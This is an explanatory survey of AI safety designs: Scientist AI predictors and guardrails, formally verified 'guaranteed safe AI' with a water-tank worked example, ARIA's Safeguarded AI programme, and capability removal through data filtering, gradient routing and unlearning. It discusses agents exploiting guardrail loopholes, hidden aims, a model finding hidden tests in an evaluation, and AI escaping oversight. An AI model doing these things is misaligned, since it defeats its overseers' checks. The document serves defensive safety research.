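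Bengio and colleagues therefore define a property called consequence invariance, which requires a predictor to give the same answers after any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. One such relabelling swaps left and right along the number line, so the predictor's forecast of a step to the right from +3 must equal its forecast of a step to the left from −3. The steering system breaks this rule because it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right from both positions.

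Bengio and colleagues proved that the ideal average has this property. A partly trained network won't have it exactly, because its errors are uneven, so the researchers require the training process to have it instead. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version the same way, so it can't select one because it leads to a more desirable future.

The protection has acknowledged limits. A predictor could still pull the marker towards zero from both sides, because mirroring leaves this behaviour unchanged. In general, the property rules out steering only where the system can describe an equally likely alternative future. It is also difficult to check from the outside whether a training process has this property.

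### The theorem

To state their main result, Bengio and colleagues first define a dangerous predictor. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Let P be the ideal average and Q a trained predictor. The danger of Q is

a(Q) = logit P(H | Q answers behind the guardrail) − logit P(H | no answers)

or zero if this is negative, where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). If using Q raised the probability of H from one in a million to one in 100,000, its danger would be about 2.3. A predictor counts as dangerous if this number exceeds a limit that the designers set.

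Next they sort predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the ideal. Among randomly initialised predictors, let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

The proof is short. In each band, training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C, so the share afterward is at most C · R. Since this holds in every band, it also holds across all bands combined. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

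The theorem assumes that some finite C exists, and according to the paper, neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. The safety case therefore depends on the reasons for thinking both numbers are small.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small C is that training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

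The argument also has a geometric version. Suppose predictors in a band can differ from the ideal in d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm. If their errors point in random directions, the harmful directions contain m/d of the squared error on average. With a million directions and 10,000 harmful ones, that is 1%. The chance that a predictor has at least 2% of its squared error in those directions is less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

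But neural networks rarely make mistakes independently. In the million-step puzzle, some of a small model's errors clustered on the same moves even though each call was separate. A predictor that mistook a certain kind of manipulation for kindness could misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one misconception. Such a predictor is dangerous by the paper's definition whether or not it has anything like a goal, so R has to include it. Bengio and colleagues describe the 1% figure as illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that their geometric estimate could collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors in a band commonly vary.

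R is also hard to measure. The bands that matter most contain only good predictors, and developers could initialise any number of networks at random without finding one. The paper suggests training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### What the safety case leaves open

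Even if C and R are tiny, a predictor close to the ideal is safe only if the ideal is safe. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that the ideal average, used behind the guardrail, would not raise the risk of H beyond the limit. As in the slot machine example, many individually acceptable actions can add up to a large risk. The ideal can also be wrong, because it reflects only what the data support. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor may miss it.

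Much of the training procedure is still specified only as requirements. There is no finished algorithm for rewriting text as statements, and there are only informal arguments that a network would come to interpret "the claim is true" as intended. The safety case also doesn't cover attackers who craft misleading questions, groups of interacting predictors, or developers who choose the data or starting weights to produce a harmful result.

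The 2026 paper reports no experiments but proposes several. Researchers could test whether a Predictor distinguishes a claim from the fact that someone made it, and whether its answers stay the same under translation and rewording. They could also fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and compare its reasoning and safety with the original's. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

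### Approximation and hidden knowledge

A trained network only approximates the ideal average, and an agent may find the guardrail's worst errors. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 10,000 sufficiently different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

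Bengio and colleagues replied in 2026 that the guardrail can use conservative margins and withhold answers when it is uncertain. They also proved that cases where the network is confident but the ideal is not become vanishingly rare with enough training. But the proof assumes that the network converges to the ideal on the questions people typically ask it. An agent searching for a loophole asks unusual questions, and Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks for future work.

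A related worry is that a network's answers may leave out information it has. Christiano and two colleagues described this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. For example, a network might detect signs of fraud in a company's accounts but answer as if it had not. The 2026 reply relies on the Explainer, which writes out the reasons for an answer. The Predictor has to assign each reason a probability, and these probabilities go into the final answer, so reasons that don't support the answer should increase the training loss.

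This ties the stated reasoning to the answer more closely than in current language models, whose written reasoning may leave out what influenced their answers. But the Predictor can also answer directly, without stating reasons that could be checked. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in statements, and that they have solved only part of the problem. They argue that a hidden aim could do serious harm only by causing a coordinated pattern of errors, so the argument again depends on whether R is small.

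### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, for example by influencing an election or starting a bank run. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that Scientist AI could instead make forecasts about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect. In that world, the system can't make its forecast come true, but the forecast may be wrong about the real world once people read it.

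The 2026 design includes the effect of publication instead. The system looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if it is 50% or higher, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct. In other cases, no forecast is correct. Suppose a traffic jam has an 80% chance of happening if the forecast is below 50%, and a 10% chance if it is 50% or higher, because drivers stay at home. A forecast just below 50% comes closest, but is still wrong by just over 30 percentage points.

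Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary software choose which forecast to publish, following explicit, audited rules. It could choose the less harmful of two correct forecasts, publish an approximation when no forecast would be correct, or publish nothing. The system would still influence events, since publishing a 5% chance that a bank will fail may save the bank. But people can read the rules and argue about them, which they couldn't do if the network had learned to prefer one outcome.

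### Turning a predictor into an agent

The guarantees cover the Predictor, but Bengio and colleagues say people could still make it part of an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. A better Predictor would make this agent more capable. Another model could suggest the actions, much as GPT-4 did for AutoGPT.

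Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor would lose none of the information in ordinary training text, so anyone with unrestricted access to it could calculate the probability of each possible next word and use it to generate text. This would recreate a language model that imitates people, including the motives the design tries to leave out.

They reply that agency is safer in code that people can inspect than in a network's parameters. The software around the Predictor can search databases, run programs and take other actions, subject to the guardrail. If a trained component selects the tools, developers should reward it for improving predictions, not for its effects on the world. They give the same answer to the objection that a system without agency could not compete with agents. LawZero says its current research includes extending Scientist AI to agents.

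An explicit goal is easy to change, as in Drexler's open agency. But someone who reads the instruction "increase profits" may not foresee what a very capable planner will do to carry it out. The system's safety then depends on whether the guardrail recognises every harmful plan, and the theorem about the Predictor does not show that it will. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work.

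### Honest answers to malicious questions

Like a CoEm, a predictor with no aims of its own would not refuse a harmful request. If a terrorist asked which of several methods would contaminate a reservoir most effectively, an honest answer would help the attack. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety case, but they would release the Predictor's answers only through a guardrail, partly to prevent such misuse.

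The guardrail can help prevent misuse by outsiders who can only use the finished service. It estimates whether releasing an answer would make the designated harm more likely, so it could withhold the answer about the reservoir even though the Predictor can produce it. But anyone who steals the Predictor can run it without the guardrail, and whoever runs the whole system can decide what counts as harm. A government, for example, could set the guardrail to block only answers that threaten the government.

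## Limits proved from a model of the world

An agent could look for actions whose risk LawZero's guardrail underestimates. A stricter rule would let a system act only after a computer has checked a proof that the results stay within stated limits, or that the chance of exceeding them is small enough. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described a family of designs that follow this rule. Their co-authors included Bengio and several specialists in formal verification, the practice of proving properties of programs.

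### World model, specification and verifier

These designs have three parts. The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. The specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

In the formal definition, the specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to the system's policy π and the world model m. This number could be the probability that the system ever injures someone. The verifier computes or bounds the number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe only if the result is in a permitted range.

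The world model can return a set of possibilities instead of one exact prediction, but the proof then has to hold for all of them. For example, a self-driving car's world model could assume that a pedestrian moves at most three metres in any direction in the next second. A proof based on that assumption doesn't depend on predicting what the pedestrian will do, though the car may have to drive slowly near people.

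Proofs are often hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

### A controller for a water tank

Suppose a water company has a tank 10 metres deep and wants it never to overflow or run dry. Let x be the water level in metres above the half-full mark, so x must stay between −5 and 5. A controller sets a pump every hour. According to the company's world model,

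xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + dₜ, with dₜ between −0.5 and 0.5

where u is the change made by the pump and d is the effect of unexpected demand.

The company asks a general AI model for a controller, and the model proposes u = −0.1x, which corrects a tenth of the deviation every hour. The level then follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + dₜ. If x is between −5 and 5 now, its size an hour later is at most

0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5

The same calculation applies to every later hour, so the level never leaves the range under any possible pattern of demand, including patterns nobody has tested.

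The verifier can check any proposal of the form u = −kx. It accepts k only if |1 − k| × 5 + 0.5 is at most 5, which is true for k from 0.1 to 1.9. It would reject k = 2.5 whatever argument the AI model gave for it. The AI model may be able to write malware, but the only thing connected to the pump is a formula with one adjustable number. The limit therefore applies to the deployed controller and does not reduce the capability of the model that proposed it. Dalrymple credits Drexler's open agency model with an earlier version of this separation.

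The controller is harmless partly because the company accepts only a number. If the AI model could submit a whole program, the specification would also have to rule out programs that control the pump correctly but send the company's customer records to a stranger.

Even a single number leaves the AI model some freedom. With k = 1.9, the level can swing from nearly full to nearly empty and back every two hours. This meets the specification but could soon wear out the pump.

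### When the world model is wrong

Now suppose the pump is only half as powerful as the company thinks. The formula u = −0.1x then corrects a twentieth of the deviation, so the true factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9. A full tank could rise to 0.95 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.25 and overflow. The smallest range R that the company can now guarantee satisfies

R = 0.95R + 0.5

which gives R = 10, twice the original range and twice what the tank can hold. The original proof contains no mistake in its algebra, but it describes a different pump. Starting from half full, the tank would overflow after 14 hours of the greatest unexpected inflow. A trial with ordinary demand might never reveal the problem.

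The company can protect itself by putting its uncertainty into the world model:

| Assumption about the pump | Values of k that pass |
|---|---|
| Works at full power | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Works at anything from half to full power | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| May fail completely | none |

A proof can easily allow for a weak pump, because the AI model only has to propose a stronger correction, but it can't allow for a broken pump unless the company adds a second pump or an overflow channel.

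Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use. If the level differs from the prediction by more than half a metre, the world model is wrong and a backup system should take over. In this example the level can't leave the range without such a mismatch, so the monitor would raise the alarm no later than the hour of the overflow, though it might not do so any earlier. The backup must also be able to reach a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

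Dalrymple and colleagues also give a bound for a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step: a guarantee covering n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound falls to about 42% over a year. They suggest authorising a system for a limited time and checking it again before renewal.

### Where the models and specifications come from

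Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI write the model as a readable program for experts to audit. The most ambitious option is to prove that a model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They think a readable world model may be easier to obtain than a readable AI system, much as the rules of chess are simpler than the skill of a strong player.

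Specifications become difficult to write once they involve people. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. They give every outcome a value from 0 to 1, and an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below a default value and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a chatbot advises a patient to delay treatment, the outcome is worth 0.4, and better advice would have led to 0.8. The advice was harmful if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.3. Somebody has to choose the default, and no proof can show that the choice was right.

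*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about mathematical guarantees in general. A proof of safety can be correct and still leave room for a catastrophe if its definition of safety is too narrow.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027.

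ARIA's programme originally had three parts. One would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit to develop AI that could use those tools. The third would apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

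ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon gain most of the skills needed anyway, so a dedicated team would add little. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but let the first-round projects continue. It moved its applications work towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

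Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, has two parts, tools and applications. It drops the effort to build agreement on gatekeepers because Ammann thinks timely international consensus is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, which changes the purpose of the proofs. A gatekeeper would restrict what a powerful AI system could do, whereas a verified water-control program makes one target harder to attack without reducing the attacker's abilities.

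The new tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One is a database that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. Ammann also wants the tools to handle certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. In the tank example, the range from −5 to 5 is a certificate, because one line of arithmetic confirms it once someone proposes it. For a neural network that controls a power grid, a person may be unable to write a certificate by hand, so developers would train a second network to serve as one.

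Results from the applications are still preliminary. The project that ARIA describes in most detail concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA does not report any use of a controller with a safety proof in a real supply chain.

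### Can AI write verified software?

Software is a good place to start because its environment can be simple to describe. A developer who wants to prove that a program translated from one language to another behaves like the original needs to model the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, but not the weather or the human body.

An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that such proofs can improve security in practice. It used verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, in machines including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. But Ammann notes that producing such proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the software.

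She expects AI to change this. As evidence of how quickly AI can now program, she cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But the test measured writing software, which is much easier than proving that software has no security holes. ARIA treats AI-assisted verification at scale as a hypothesis to test. A later version of its *Safeguarded AI* describes a funding call in which teams build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each component.

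Dalrymple pointed out that a proof is also harder to cheat on than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. An AI system that finds the hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, gains nothing from them if it has to supply a proof. But it could still exploit a careless specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people review specifications, which they still have to trust even when a machine checks the proofs.

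### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious threats involve the physical and social world. The software for NASA's Perseverance lander came with a proof that certain programming errors would not make the software fail. The proof did not cover the landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

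Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested verifying that the risk of harm from any requested sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, simulating one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes was about the limit of the science, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of a body as its starting point.

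He also doubts that AI will solve this in time. AI is getting better at proving theorems, but he sees little sign that it will soon supply complete models of biology. Even a correct proof wouldn't show that a buyer's machine matches the one described in the proof, and checking that would take continuous inspection of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

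### The proponents' replies

A reader objected that Dickson had chosen an impossible version of the DNA proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggested a narrower version, in which machines provably cannot make certain pathogens. This version needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to recognise them. It is much more realistic, but it gives no protection against dangerous sequences missing from the list. Dickson's criticism of the broader proposal is fair, because that proposal appears in the same paper.

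Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as with the weak pump. This works if the uncertainty is small enough that some useful action can still be proved safe. They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough, in which case an adequate world model must be possible. But the system needs to predict only how its own plan will go, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The system's knowledge may also be in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

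Proponents' last reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one, because regulators can then ask whether the pump really has the stated power, which is a better question than whether the company's AI seems trustworthy. But stating the assumptions doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

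Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, replied to Dickson in the comments on the article, arguing that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. The same answer applies to Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which argues that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are computationally intractable. Such results concern the hardest cases, which a designer can often avoid. The water company did so by accepting only controllers of the form u = −kx.

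Omohundro also thinks physicists already have a complete theory of everything that matters in daily life, and that engineers can base their models on it. Another commenter replied that physicists can't derive how water freezes under pressure from that theory alone. They rely on experiments, and engineers build in large margins to cover effects they can't model.

Another commenter thought that proving a program safe from attack was much easier than proving it harmless to everything else. Even if a developer proved that a program always meets its specification, a series of innocent-looking requests from it might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program could contact.

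When pressed, Omohundro described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wants verified software, cryptography and hardware, including controls on the computing power available to AI systems. ARIA's programme has since moved in a similar direction, and many of Dickson's objections are weaker there because engineers design the systems they need to model. Progress in physical industries looks slower. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles, high-performance computing and communication networks. In all four fields, it found little use of formal verification and no safety guarantees that hold when conditions change.

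Verified infrastructure also restrains only the AI systems that run on it or attack it. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before they do to be the most dangerous.

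## Leaving out knowledge, skills or generality

The AI model that designed the water company's controller could pass on only one number, but it may still have contained the knowledge needed to write malware. Developers can also try to make a model that lacks such dangerous knowledge. They can keep the standard training method but remove dangerous text before pretraining, control where the network stores what it learns, or alter the finished model. More radically, they can train a model for a single field so that it never becomes general.

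### Removing documents before pretraining

A model can't recall an arbitrary fact it never read, so the most direct approach is to delete the text that contains it. Anthropic tried this with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored every document in the training data for harmfulness, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

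On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers count this as a reduction of a third because guessing alone gives 25%. If each model had either learned an answer or guessed among four options, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. Scores on harmless tests, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence that filtering bounds capability, because the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with and the filtered model kept about two-thirds of it.

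The team's best classifier on artificial test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training data. When the researchers added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged any document that contained two or more terms associated with biological threats. The strict version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final stage with more specialised text. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged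 documents in the final stage, which reduced deletions there to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about fairly harmless facts that overlap with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal response to hazardous text. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge or common sense. However, the unfiltered model had limited ability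 and scored just over 50% on the original test, so the experiment removed only a modest amount of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to add protection by training the filtered models on false versions of biology papers, but this often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect the false text taught the models enough about the subject's concepts to help them guess.

No filter separates hazardous from harmless text perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from the EleutherAI study caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In a collection with a million hazardous documents, a classifier with those rates would flag 980,000 of them along with about 1.25 million harmless ones, and miss 20,000.

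### Removing single words

A document filter has to discard a whole article to remove one paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) marked individual tokens instead. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella, for example, such a filter can mark the words about disease and keep the rest.

The pair wanted models that know biology but not medicine. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because models of the size they could afford to train know too little about real weapons to show an effect. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters in two ways. In one, the model reads the marked tokens as context, but training ignores its predictions of them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each marked token, so the model never sees it.

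Placeholders worked best. With them, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of model size. The unfiltered model that matched the placeholder result would therefore be about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million parameters, and the one that matched document filtering would have about 330 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure presumably comes from extending a curve beyond the data.

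On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but no worse at less related subjects.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. Their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added random mistakes, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more text, but this makes the model worse at everything else. The labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were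 training, an option that the developer of the world's most capable model doesn't have.

A model that knows no medicine can still learn to decline medical questions. After training to refuse them, the placeholder model did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think it learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would probably struggle to make one discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

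### Keeping a subject in one part of the network

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the unwanted text. Gradient routing is meant to work even when the labels miss some of it. Normally, any training text can change any parameter. With gradient routing, developers reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and let text labelled with that subject change mainly the reserved part. After training, they delete that part.

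Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, found that the reserved part also picks up related material that was not labeled. In a model with 303 million parameters, they directed what the model learned from predicting the word "California" into a single number in its internal state. After training, that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though the researchers had not singled out those words. They call this absorption. They propose that once the reserved part helps predict related text, less error remains to correct, so training doesn't build the same feature elsewhere.

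One experiment compared gradient routing with filtering on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. Stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, about a fifth of the total, made up the unwanted subject. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did. When all of them were labelled, filtering was more durable. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

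In a model with 700 million parameters, the team routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons severely damaged the model, raising its loss on ordinary text by 1.9. After a short repair and a little retraining on virology to test durability, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on virology. This means the probability the model gave to the right next token was typically 3% lower than before on ordinary text and 17% lower on virology. The team found the difference striking, but with a drop of only 17%, the model presumably still knew a good deal of virology.

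Shilov and colleagues reduced the damage with a variant called selective gradient masking. Let θ₁ be the parameters to keep and θ₂ the ones to delete. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only θ₂.
- For text labelled as harmless, the network runs with θ₂ set to zero, and only θ₁ changes.
- Text without a confident label changes both.

The second rule prepares the network for the end of training, when developers set θ₂ to zero for good.

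The team used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with a model trained without biology articles and another trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. At the same level of performance on the remaining subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either model trained on filtered data. The masked model needed 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

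In a simpler test, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Masking removed Spanish better than filtering whenever some of the Spanish text had no label, but it left the model worse at English. As the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the parameters that were meant to be kept. If that trend continued well beyond 64 million parameters, which is still tiny for a language model, the method would suit large models better than small ones.

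### Changing a finished model

Filtering and routing require a developer to train a new model and label a great deal of text, while unlearning starts from a finished model and needs only a few examples. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when the model processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps that activity as it was for other text.

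Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how shallow such a change can be. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English one on text in both languages, by lowering

Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

where p(y) is the English model's probability for the next token y and q(y) is the bilingual model's. This continued until the two gave almost the same probabilities. When the team then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model improved much faster.

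This result matters for bounding capability because it shows that two models can give nearly the same outputs even though one still has most of what it needs for a skill and the other never learned that skill. Testing their outputs on those texts would not have told them apart, so anyone who claims that a model lacks a skill has to know how the developer trained it.

A randomly initialized network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. This suggested combining unlearning with distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs. The developer first suppresses the unwanted skill in the old model, then trains a new network to copy the suppressed model. The new network learns the old one's remaining skills but mostly not the suppressed one.

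The result depends on how well the first step worked. In one experiment, the goal was to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide while keeping its ability to add and subtract. A method that makes the model maximally uncertain about multiplication and division left it with 1.3% accuracy on those problems and 80% on addition and subtraction. With RMU, the figures were 6.8% and 62%, and the distilled copy was less durable.

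Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mixed its parameters θ with random noise N to get

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

and then trained this damaged network to copy the suppressed model. The constant β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both 1 the network is completely fresh, so developers can choose how much durability to pay for. At the strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

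English and Korean have little in common, so the parts of a network that handle them may have little in common too. Separating dangerous biology from useful biology should be harder. The team reports that the method also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions about weapons.

### How durable the restrictions are

Researchers measure durability by how much further training a restricted model needs to regain the removed subject. Chen and colleagues left such tests to future work, but the other large comparisons give these results:

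| Study | Parameters | Removed subject | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | biological threats | resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | medicine | 13 times as many tokens as RMU with placeholders, 1.5 times with document filtering |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | biology | 92 million tokens with masking, 85–92 million with filtering, 13 million with RMU |
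| Lee and colleagues | 100 million | Korean | in the best cases, close to a model that never learned Korean |

The tests differ too much to rank the studies, but within each study, keeping knowledge of a subject out of the parameters was more durable than suppressing it afterwards. For the EleutherAI models, it was more than ten times as durable as restrictions added after pretraining.

The 300 million tokens in the largest study are about 0.05% of the original training tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not very much in absolute terms. They expect a shortage of good data on the removed subject to be the greater obstacle. None of the models they tested withstood the strongest combination of tests.

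### What a model can still look up or work out

Even a perfect filter limits only what the model has stored, so the model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such text, so the two methods complement each other.

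A filtered model with a search engine could therefore recover much of what the filter removed. The team replies that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when the task calls for a model that can read hundreds of papers in an afternoon and combine them.

A company that keeps its model on its own computers could use this weakness by connecting a database of sensitive biology to it only for users the company trusts. Conjecture's empty language models, which would have received their facts one at a time, were a more extreme version of the same idea.

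A model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains. It can't do this for arbitrary facts, but a model that can add can multiply 7 by 8 by adding 7 eight times, even if a developer removed multiplication. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon, so a filter broad enough to be safe might make the model useless for biology. A model can also learn from small remnants of what was filtered out. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

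The experiments provide little evidence about how much a model could infer in this way. Most of the models had fewer than two billion parameters, and the tests mainly measured how well they predicted text or answered short questions. A frontier model that reasons for hours might reconstruct far more.

Broad skills are even harder to remove. To keep a model from learning to plan, a developer would have to delete recipes, travel guides, chess commentary, military history and most computer programs from its training data, and the remaining text would be of little use.

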